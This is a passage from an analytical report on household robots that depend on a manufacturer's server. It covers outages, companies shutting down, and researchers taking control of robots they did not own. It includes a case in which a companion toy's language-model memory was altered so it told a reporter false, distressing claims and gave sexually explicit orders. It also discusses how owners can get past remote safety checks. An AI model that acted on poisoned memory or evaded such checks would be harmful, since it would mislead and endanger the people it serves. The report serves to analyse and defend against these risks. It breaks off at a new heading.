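Their standard robot has three cameras, each producing a 224-by-224-pixel image. Uncompressed, the three images total about 3.6 million bits. A gigabit cable could carry them in about 4 milliseconds, but a home connection that uploads 20 million bits a second would take about 180 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues consider ten decisions a second acceptable, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each, so the upload alone would take too long on the home connection. Compressing the images, as the Qwen Team did, would make the upload much faster.

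VLA-Perf's estimates are optimistic. For one VLA on a desktop graphics card, it predicted 14.7 milliseconds with one camera and 30.4 with three, but well-tuned software took 20.0 and 36.8. It also assumes a fixed delay for each network, so it can't predict the occasional very late reply. It is useful for comparing designs, but a manufacturer shouldn't use it to decide how long a robot can safely wait for a reply.

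The connection can also change as the robot moves. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses where to send its next request from. It estimates how long the upload, the server's work and the reply will take, and adds a margin based on how much the server's earlier times varied. It then picks a place with a good enough signal to send the request, from which it can also receive the answer before it finishes its current step.

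Suppose a robot is walking 6 metres down a hall at 1 metre per second, and a full exchange with the server takes 4 seconds. It has to send its next request within the first 2 metres, or it will reach the end of the hall without further instructions. If the far end has no signal, it has to send the request even earlier, so that the reply arrives before it loses the connection.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using a map of signal strengths measured in a real building and artificial server delays. It completed more tasks and had fewer failed requests than the methods they compared it with. Obstacle avoidance ran on the robot throughout. The method would suit a house with a weak signal in one bedroom, but it can't help when the whole house is offline.

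### How much downtime to expect

A server that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The robot also needs the home's internet line. If the line is as reliable as the server and they fail at different times, the robot is cut off for about seventeen and a half hours a year.

The length of each failure matters as much as the total downtime. Nine hours could be more than 500 one-minute interruptions, which would hardly bother someone waiting for the laundry. It could also be a single failure lasting from breakfast until evening, which would be serious for someone who needs the robot's help to get out of bed.

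Fleet-wide failures are harder to cope with than local ones. If one disabled person's internet line fails, a care agency can send somebody to help. But if the manufacturer's server fails, every client who relies on its robots needs help at the same time, and the agency won't have enough staff.

### Refusing to act or carrying on

When a fail-closed robot can't reach the server, it can refuse new tasks, abandon the task it has started or cut power to its motors. Refusing new tasks is usually safest, because stopping a task partway can be dangerous.

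| What the robot is doing | If its motors lose power | A safer response to a lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | It stops on the floor | Stop or finish the room |
| Walking on two legs | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Sit or kneel, then stop |
| Carrying a hot pan | It may drop or spill the pan | Put the pan on the nearest heatproof surface |
| Lifting a person | It may drop the person | Lower the person onto the bed or chair |

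Freezing can be dangerous even when the robot still has power. A robot that freezes while holding a person leaves them suspended in its arms until the connection returns.

A manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by having the server approve a way to end each task before the task begins. For example, the server would approve lifting someone out of bed only together with a plan for lowering them back, which the robot could carry out at any time without asking again. This is enough when the server only checks plans. If a model on the server decides each movement as the task proceeds, the robot also needs enough onboard software to finish safely by itself.

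A fail-open robot avoids stranding people, but its owner can easily escape the check by unplugging the router or blocking the server's address, much as Harishankar blocked his vacuum's telemetry. This takes hardly any skill and no root access or replacement model. A fail-open check therefore won't stop an owner who knows about the loophole, though it can still catch honest mistakes and people who don't know about it.

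One compromise is a permit, and another is to treat a failure of the manufacturer's server differently from a failure of the owner's connection. A company that makes heated beds already does something similar because of what happened to its customers in October 2025.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Many home devices use servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so a failure there can affect products from many manufacturers at once. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an outage in its Northern Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. Two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and left the address of an important database blank. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but services that relied on the database took up to twelve hours longer to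 recover.

The episode lasted about fourteen and a half hours. A device that needed one of the affected services throughout would have had more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in a year and a half.

During an AWS outage, some owners of Eight Sleep's smart beds couldn't turn down the heat and others were stuck sitting up, 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reported. One woman had to unplug her bed. The beds were working again by 6 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating*. Users also reported trouble with Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* lists an automated cat litter box among the affected devices.

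Many of the beds seem to have kept running their last command. For a robot, that could be worse than not acting. Gizmodo's *Roomba Users Unable to Access Device Features* reports that during an earlier AWS outage, some Roombas kept cleaning and their child locks prevented owners from sending them back to their docks. A robot that can hurt someone needs a stop button on its body that works without a network, even when the owner has locked its other controls.

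After the outage, Eight Sleep added a "Backup Mode", in which the phone app controls the bed directly over Bluetooth. According to Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, the mode starts automatically when a bed has been without WiFi for five minutes. If the company's cloud fails instead, its staff turn the mode on for the affected beds. Owners can then change the temperature, flatten the bed and stop an alarm, but the automatic adjustments that depend on the server don't run.

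The five-minute rule is fine for a bed because the owner is allowed to adjust the heat anyway. If a robot with a remote plan check followed the same rule, its owner could avoid the check by unplugging the router and waiting five minutes.

The rule for cloud failures would be more useful on a robot. If the server that checks robots' plans fails, the manufacturer's staff could send a signed notice through a different cloud provider, allowing robots to work without the check for an hour. An owner couldn't bypass the check by unplugging a router, because the robot would still need the notice. But the notice wouldn't reach a house whose own internet connection was down, and a dangerous owner could wait for a server outage and use the robot then.

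A robot also has to recognise that the server has failed. AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account check if the check stopped responding. During the outage the account system kept responding but gave invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A fail-open robot could have the same problem. It would keep working if the server stopped responding, but if a faulty server rejected every plan, the robot would carry out none of them.

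### What happens when every permit expires at once

AWS also had trouble with its "leases", which are much like permits. One of its systems keeps a lease on each physical computer AWS rents out and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on the broken database, so the leases began to expire. Customers' programs that were already running kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a computer without a lease.

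When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., a large number of computers needed new leases at the same time. The renewals took so long that they timed out and had to be queued again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system. Every computer had a lease by 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed.

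A manufacturer with a large fleet could run into the same problem. Suppose a million robots lose their permits during an outage, and the server can renew 500 a second. Renewing them all would take 33 minutes at best. If each robot gives up after 30 seconds and sends a new request, the server could spend most of its time answering requests that the robots have already abandoned.

To prevent this, robots can wait a random time before asking again, and wait longer after each failure. The server can also renew permits first for people who depend on their robots. When choosing how long a permit should last, a manufacturer still has to allow for both the outage and the time it takes to renew the whole fleet.

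### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A remote check can also fail when too many machines request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. The cars are a good comparison for a fail-closed robot because they were able to drive but had to wait for approval.

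Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic lights started going dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed down, so some cars sat at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to move it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The company adds in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

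So the cars' software mostly worked, but there were too few people to answer the cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This could have cut some cars off from their helpers altogether, though Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog.

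A backlog like this can grow quickly. If 15 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 10, after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. A plan check that runs entirely on software can handle a rush by using more computers. But if it sends doubtful plans to a person, it could develop a backlog like Waymo's, because many owners will ask their robots to do unusual things in an emergency.

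The stopped cars also hindered the emergency response. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

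Some of the cars also blocked each other. According to a Stanford CIS post, this is hard to fix if remote staff treat each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can. Stopping a single car for two minutes is usually a reasonable precaution, but stopping hundreds can close a street.

A household robot that stops in a hallway is mostly an inconvenience, but twenty robots stopped in the corridors of a hospital or care home could block an evacuation. Each robot should therefore have a manual release that frees its wheels, so anyone can push it aside without calling the manufacturer. The release wouldn't weaken the plan check, because it doesn't let anyone give the robot a new task.

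Waymo has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In effect, the company, rather than the cars, now relaxes a fail-closed check when it knows there is an emergency.

In a later and more sudden failure, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the roads of Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police told AP that more than 100 had stopped and that nobody was hurt. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* reported that the disruption lasted around two hours and led to at least three accidents.

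Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either a cloud connection problem or a software flaw had made the robotaxis perform a "safe stop". If the connection was to blame, Wuhan is a clear example of a fail-closed rule endangering people, because some of the cars stopped on an expressway. The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide (S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

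### When the company closes

An outage ends after some hours, but a company that closes may never turn its server back on. The owners' loss then depends on how much of the robot's software ran on the server.

Moxie, a companion robot for children, lost almost all its functions. Its manufacturer, Embodied, decided to close when new funding it had expected didn't come. Embodied told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie needed the cloud, that nobody could replicate its services locally and that it would stop interacting with their children. The company could not afford to offer refunds. Its chief executive told Popular Science (*I love you… goodbye*) that some parents had offered to pay higher subscription fees and others had asked Embodied to release the technology.

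Embodied then found a way to do what it had called impossible by preparing OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer. To connect to it, the robots needed an update that owners had to install before the company's servers shut down on 30 January 2025. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie keeps features such as reading activities and daily missions, but many owners may have missed the deadline or found the setup too hard. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* does not guarantee that the software will work or be secure.

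Neato's robot vacuums lost fewer functions when their cloud service ended. The German company Vorwerk bought Neato in 2017, closed it in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud running for another five years. On 6 October 2025, Vorwerk announced the end of the service, about three years early. The vacuums still clean in manual mode, but owners can't control them from the app, set a schedule or use their maps, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. One owner of two vacuums was offered 18 euros for each.

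Vorwerk argued that the old software no longer met security and data protection requirements. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* quotes an email to owners that gives the same reason. The reason may well be true, since somebody has to keep repairing a server that can command thousands of robots. But Vorwerk could have foreseen that security standards would rise when it made the promise in 2023.

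Nearly 4,700 people signed a petition asking Vorwerk to restore the service or release the code. The company said it had considered releasing the code but would have to separate it from other Vorwerk products and work out who owned which parts. Home Assistant, a popular program for controlling household devices from one's own computer, couldn't replace the service because it reached the vacuums through Neato's servers. Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac* explains that new users can no longer connect a Neato vacuum and that existing connections may last only until the cloud shuts down. Software on a home computer doesn't give an owner local control if it can reach the robot only with the manufacturer's permission.

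According to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, Vorwerk later offered a new vacuum to people in Europe who had bought a Neato since May 2023 and used its cloud features. Vorwerk could afford this because it is still in business, whereas Embodied had run out of money.

A company can end a service without going out of business. Consumer Reports' *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young* mentions that Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest thermostats, and that Roomba owners worried when the manufacturer, iRobot, was running out of money. A robot's motors can last for many years, so some owners will probably still be using their tethered robots when the manufacturer ends support.

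### Releasing the server code

The most obvious remedy is to make manufacturers release their server code when they end a service. Moxie shows that this can work, but also that the robot has to accept a new server, which may require an update signed with the manufacturer's secret key. If the company closes suddenly, there may be nobody left to sign it.

When a manufacturer starts selling a robot, it could leave the server code and a signed final update with a trustee, who would release both if the service ended. It would also have to keep the code separate from its other products, which would avoid the difficulty Vorwerk described. The trustee should test the package every year, because code that nobody has run since the robot's launch may not work when owners need it.

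A simpler method is to have the robot unlock itself after, say, 90 days without contact from the server. But an owner could then unlock it by unplugging the router for 90 days, even if the company is still in business. A signed update from a trustee avoids this loophole, since an owner can't produce one by staying offline.

Releasing the code weakens safety, however, because an owner who runs the plan check at home can turn it off. This hardly matters for a robot like Moxie. But if a manufacturer of robots strong enough to lift a person closed and released its code, every owner could remove the check.

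For strong robots, the trustee could pass the server to another company or an independent body, which would keep the check running. A bankrupt manufacturer can't pay for that, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a fee included in the price of each robot. If nobody will take over the server, the robots have to be unlocked or shut down for good. If they are shut down, money set aside at the time of sale could at least pay for refunds, which Moxie's owners didn't get when they lost their service.

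## Whether the maker's connection is a greater danger than the misuse it prevents

If the manufacturer's server fails, a whole fleet of robots can be left idle, but an intruder who gains control of the server could use the robots to harm their owners. Such an intruder could reach every home that has one, whereas an owner who misuses a robot endangers only the people near it. The connection is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it adds.

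### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

In 2021, the Chinese company Unitree released a robot dog called the Go1, with prices starting at around $2,500. Two security researchers who owned Go1s, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found a program that ran whenever the robot was switched on and, if it had an internet connection, opened a tunnel through CloudSail, a commercial remote-access service. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the notice in which the Texas hackers' group AHA! disclosed the flaw, none of the robot's documentation mentioned the tunnel, and Unitree never asked owners whether they wanted it.

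A single digital key controlled all the tunnels, and Makris and Finisterre obtained it. According to CyberInsider, the key let them see every connected robot and its internet address, open a tunnel to any robot that was online, look through its cameras and use its control page without logging in. Every Go1 also came with the same simple password for its onboard computer. Unless the owner had changed it, anyone using the tunnel could take over that computer and try to reach other machines on the owner's network.

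Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that the two researchers confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. CloudSail's records showed that 1,919 robots had connected at some time, but only two were active when the researchers looked, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Most connections came from China, and some from universities such as MIT and Princeton.

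The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-2894. OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025) rates its severity at 6.6 out of 10, or medium, though AHA!'s own notice gives 6.1. The scoring formula treats the possible damage to a robot as high but lowers the score because the attacker needs a secret key. It does not account for how many robots one key opens, so the medium rating is a poor guide to the danger for a fleet.

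A Twitter user told Unitree in December 2023 that the Go1 seemed to have a backdoor, and heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* points out that the company withdrew the key more than a year later. Unitree acted quickly only after Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025. By its own account, it changed the key on 24 March, a day later than in AHA!'s timeline, and closed the tunnel service on 29 March. The shared password remained a problem because some of the robot's own programs stop working if the owner changes it.

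### Intent or carelessness

In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree calls the flaw a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. The company blames hackers who "illegally obtained" a key stored by its supplier. It says the tunnel was meant to demonstrate remote control to customers, the robots stayed offline unless an owner connected them, and anyone who logged in could see the tunnel's files. It adds that a service agreement on its website mentioned the risks, but an owner who had never heard of the tunnel would have had no reason to look for that agreement.

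The best evidence of intent is that the program enrolled robots worldwide without asking anyone, and that Unitree left it running after the warning in 2023. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an "intentional and dangerous breach", but the statement Axios quotes contains no proof of intent.

The tunnel seems more likely to be the result of carelessness than of spying. Makris and Finisterre found the remains of an older tunnel program on the robot and an unfinished payment page on Unitree's website, which suggest that the company started building a paid remote-control service and never finished it. A spy would probably have hidden the files and chosen a better password to keep other spies out. Unitree's later robots also had basic security flaws that gave the company no special access. But a tunnel left through carelessness would be just as useful to anyone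 who decided to spy later, and Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether the cause was carelessness or spying.

Unitree's intent affects how far anyone should trust the company with another server, but it makes little difference to how exposed Go1 owners were. The robot had a backdoor either way, because it had a means of access that Unitree had not told them about.

### Four servers that let people reach robots they didn't own

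A server has to establish who is connecting (authentication) and what that person may do (authorisation). A hotel that checks each guest's passport and then hands out keys that open every room has done only the authentication. Four robot manufacturers made mistakes of roughly this kind in cases that became public in 2026.

In the best-known case, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with the digital token that proved he owned it. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI encrypted the vacuums' messages on the way to its servers but did not restrict whose messages a connected customer could read.

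Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's report, describes what Azdoufal showed a journalist in February. In nine minutes his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries. Using only its serial number, he found a vacuum that the journalist's colleague had been reviewing, saw that it was cleaning the living room, and produced an accurate floor plan of the home. He also watched video from his own vacuum without entering its PIN.

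He did not drive a stranger's vacuum. He said he had tested the steering and video with a friend, but by the day of the demonstration DJI had blocked both on other people's machines. The usual figure of about 7,000 is the number of vacuums that reported to him, and he showed control of very few.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the flaw itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI's earlier statement to The Verge linked nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices but allowed for "a handful of potential exceptions". DJI also told The Verge that it had fixed the problem, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting to him, because the first repair had not reached all of the company's servers.

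DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries. By September the company was selling a successor, which Campbell (2026) covered in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

The flaw in Shark's vacuums was more serious, because it let an attacker use one vacuum's credentials to run commands on another with root access. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, but SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had not restricted the certificate to that vacuum. Tom's Hardware reported that anyone who extracted a certificate could send commands to other Shark vacuums. A researcher known as tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought, and used the first one's certificate to take control of the second.

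For a day, tokay0 also monitored one of Amazon's server regions, where over 1.5 million Shark serial numbers turned up. Roughly 674,000 vacuums answered in a way that suggested they had the command feature, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). About that many might have been open to attack, but tokay0 didn't hack them. He had reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), a professional security tester calls the flaw a classic failure of authorisation.

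Another case involving Azdoufal, in October, concerned Energize Lab's Eiliko, a small toy companion robot that converses through a language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how he altered the memory of one that a Verge reporter had bought. The toy started calling the reporter Martha and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car, so some of the model's safeguards survived, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Azdoufal said an attacker could alter all 68,000 robots at once, but he didn't try to do so.

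The fourth case involves both a server and a wireless attack from close by. In August, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range without a password. One part of the attack used Unitree's cloud, which would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned it. A hacked G1 could then attack another one nearby, which Laflamme tested with two robots in one room.

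| Robot | Control demonstrated on | Robots that might have been exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Azdoufal's own vacuum; he also reported a test with a friend | About 7,000 | DJI updated its servers on 8 and 10 February; at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February |
| Shark vacuums | A second vacuum that the researcher owned | Unknown; about 674,000 gave a relevant reply | SharkNinja repaired its cloud on 20 July |
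| Eiliko | One reporter's toy | About 68,000 | Energize Lab would not answer The Verge's questions |
| Unitree G1 | Two robots in one room | Robots with the affected software and within Bluetooth range of an attacker or an infected robot | Unitree repaired its cloud in July; Laflamme has not checked the September update for the robot |

Nobody in these cases demonstrated moving a fleet of robots at once, and the researchers had good reasons not to try. But strangers do attack household robots when they can. In 2024, according to the Verge report, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums, used them to chase people's pets and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

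When South Korean government agencies examined robot vacuums in 2025, they found ways to spy through models from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal but rated Samsung's and LG's highly. Such flaws are common but seem avoidable.

### Ways in that need no server

Removing the manufacturer's server would not make a robot safe from intruders. Makris and Finisterre published another attack, UniPwn, in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that four Unitree models, two robot dogs and two humanoids, used the same built-in encryption keys for setting up WiFi over Bluetooth. Anyone nearby with those keys could get root access, and an infected robot could find and infect others in range.

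That makes UniPwn dangerous in a warehouse or a police unit with several robots. It would spread much more slowly between homes, where the next Unitree robot may be streets away. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that its spread also depends on how owners have set up and updated their machines. An attack through a server isn't limited by distance. For example, a man in Barcelona could read messages from vacuums in 24 countries.

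The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, had a similar problem. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Spain's cybersecurity agency warned that anyone on the robot's internal WiFi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator. The agency knew of no fix.

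Local flaws can take longer to fix. Makris and Finisterre told Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, after the two had gone public, Unitree announced that most of the repairs were ready and would reach robots soon. The following May, Posch (2026) reported in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that Benn Jordan had found a similar flaw in his Unitree dog. Either the repair was incomplete or his robot didn't have it.

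SharkNinja and Unitree, by contrast, repaired their server flaws without owners installing anything. Even a vacuum left unused in a cupboard since February was protected as soon as SharkNinja changed the permissions on its cloud. This is an advantage of keeping both security controls and the rules of a plan check on a server. But owners have to wait for the company to act, and SharkNinja took more than four months.

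In principle, an owner can respond to a local flaw without the manufacturer's help. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company and has separately found Unitree robots sending telemetry to China, suggests putting the robots on an isolated WiFi network and disabling Bluetooth. He told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". That requires root access, so a manufacturer that locks the robot to protect its plan check also prevents owners from fully securing it themselves.

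### What a new database adds

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group assessed 1,134 records and found that attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required physical contact with the hardware.

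Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, though it stressed that this was its own analysis, not a count of attacks.

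These figures show that robots have many flaws that can be exploited remotely and that manufacturers are slow to fix them, or at least slow to report fixing them. They can't show whether a tether makes robots less safe. The 79.1% figure combines attacks over the internet with attacks over Bluetooth from nearby, and local control would prevent only some of the internet attacks. Each record also counts once, however many robots it affects.

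The database also depends on where researchers look. Mayoral-Vilches says they concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Server flaws may well be missing from the count, because a company can find and repair a flaw on its own server without telling anyone.

A better comparison would take similar models with and without a tether and count the robots that intruders take over each year, rather than the flaws. It would also record how the intruders got in. No such study seems to exist.

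### A comparison with made-up numbers

Nobody knows how often owners would misuse capable household robots or how often an intruder would seize a fleet, but invented numbers can still illustrate how the two dangers compare.

Suppose 1 owner in 10,000 would misuse a robot each year, the tether stops half of them, and every misused or hijacked robot does the same harm. In a fleet of a million, the tether would stop 50 of the 100 owners who would otherwise misuse their robots each year.

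Now suppose that an intruder who gets control of the server makes all million robots do harm. If this has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year, it adds an average of 1,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50 harmful robots a year, which cancels the benefit. The size of the fleet makes no difference because the harm added and the harm prevented both grow in proportion to it.

More generally, the yearly chance of a hijack at which the tether stops being worthwhile is

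(misuse rate × share stopped) ÷ (share of fleet hijacked × relative harm),

where "relative harm" compares a hijacked robot with a misused one. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way:

| Assumption changed | Hijack chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| 1 owner in 1,000 would misuse a robot | 1 in 2,000 |
| The tether stops a tenth of misuse | 1 in 100,000 |
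| A hijacked robot does a tenth as much harm | 1 in 2,000 |
| The intruder reaches 1% of the fleet | 1 in 200 |

The share of misuse that the tether stops should include only misuse that a check on the robot itself would have missed. Either kind of check would probably stop a teenager or an angry owner, so an estimate of half may be far too high. The chance of a hijack should likewise include only the danger that the tether adds. A vacuum like the Romo already connects to its manufacturer's servers so that the app works away from home. Adding a plan check to that connection creates less new danger than putting an offline robot on the internet.

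A limit of 1 in 20,000 a year is very strict. With twenty manufacturers, it would allow about one hijacked fleet in a thousand years. If a manufacturer has a 1 in 20 chance each year of developing a flaw that would let an intruder move its whole fleet, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those flaws must lead to a hijack for the tether to prevent more harm than it does. Researchers often find the flaws first, but it is hard to believe that they would do so 999 times out of 1,000. An intruder might not need a flaw, either. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named stolen credentials as a leading technique.

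AI could raise or lower the risk from the maker's connection. Azdoufal runs AI strategy for a holiday rental company and says he isn't a security professional, yet with a coding tool he got into DJI's system while trying to do something else. Manufacturers can use the same tools to search their own servers for flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude models, given no hints, found 11 of 21 known "logic bugs", errors that make software do the wrong thing without crashing. A missing ownership check is an error of this kind, and intruders may find it first if the manufacturer doesn't look.

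On these assumptions, a tether that lets the server move every robot probably creates more danger than it prevents. But this conclusion depends heavily on assuming that a hijacked robot does as much harm as one misused by its owner. Many hijacked robots would be charging or alone in a room, and many intruders would want money or video, not to hurt anyone. A violent owner has a particular victim in mind and can wait until that person is asleep.

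### Why the average can mislead

Misuse and hijacking could both average 50 harmful robots a year, but hijacking would produce none in almost every year and a million in one. Hospitals can treat 50 injuries spread across a country over a year. If a million people were hurt in an afternoon, ambulances would run out and some victims would die of injuries that doctors can normally treat. If late treatment doubled the average harm per victim, the break-even chance of a hijack would fall to 1 in 40,000.

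Separate cases of misuse also give people time to respond. After the first few, the manufacturer can change a rule and the police can warn the public. A hijack could be over before most owners heard about it.

An intruder used to need a lot of labour to misuse many robots, because somebody had to steer each one. Azdoufal could drive only one vacuum at a time with his PlayStation controller. The ability to plan for themselves makes robots useful, but it also makes a large hijack practical, because an intruder could send one sentence to the whole fleet and each robot could work out a plan suited to its home.

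Fleet size also matters, even though it cancels out of the formula. A hostile government has little reason to spend a year breaking into a server that controls 500 robots, but it might well do so for 5 million. The chance of an attack therefore probably rises as the fleet grows, while there is no obvious reason for the share of owners who would misuse their robots to change.

### What an intruder can do with each kind of server

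A manufacturer can reduce the danger by limiting what its server is able to send.

| What the server can send | The worst an intruder could do with it | What could still protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal of a plan | Refuse every plan, or approve plans that the check would have blocked | The robot's own checks |
| A stop command | Halt the whole fleet | A safe way of stopping, stored on the robot |
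| Plans or movements | Direct robots to hurt people | The robot's own checks |
| New software, or commands with root access | Remove the robot's checks and then direct it | Limits built into the hardware |

A server that can only refuse or stop actions is by far the safest kind. An intruder who makes it approve everything removes the remote check but can't start a movement, so somebody still has to ask a robot to do something harmful. In the formula, the share of the fleet that the intruder could direct falls to nearly zero, so even a fairly insecure server could prevent more injuries than it causes.

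A remote plan check restrains a determined owner less than a served model does, because the check is easier to skip than the model is to replace. But a served model has to send plans to the robot, so its connection gives an intruder more power over the robot than a plan check would.

A manufacturer that does serve the model remotely can reduce the danger. It can design the robot to accept a plan only in response to a request the robot has just made, so that an intruder on the server cannot activate a million idle robots at once. The robot can also run its own collision checks on each plan and test it against a short list of fixed rules, so that an intruder would have to get past the robot's checks as well as the server's security.

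Owners could control a robot remotely without giving the server any power over its movement. The owner's phone could sign each command with a key that the company doesn't have, and the robot could ignore anything without that signature. The server would only pass messages along. If the messages were also encrypted from phone to robot, a missing permission check like DJI's would let a stranger collect only scrambled data. Finisterre made a related point about the Romo, that encrypting data on its way to a server doesn't stop people with access to the server from reading it.

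Software updates are the hardest power to give up, since manufacturers need them to repair flaws like UniPwn. They can at least keep the key that signs updates on a computer with no internet connection, so that breaking into the server isn't enough to forge an update. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes weak protection of updates across Unitree's range in February 2026, when updates were encrypted with a fixed key built into the products. Nobody had publicly shown how to install a malicious update without the owner noticing.

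The signatures also have to stay secure for as long as people own the robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December the US National Security Agency warned of AI discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A robot sold this year may therefore need a new signature method while it is still in working order.

Releasing each update to 1% of the fleet first would also help. If the robots enforced the delay themselves and the company spotted a malicious update in time, the intruder would reach only that 1%, and the break-even chance in the example would rise to 1 in 200. However, the other 99% of owners would wait longer for an urgent repair. A permanent tunnel with root access like the Go1's is harder to justify, because a technician who needs to get into a robot can ask its owner to open a connection for an hour.

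### Abuse of the stop command

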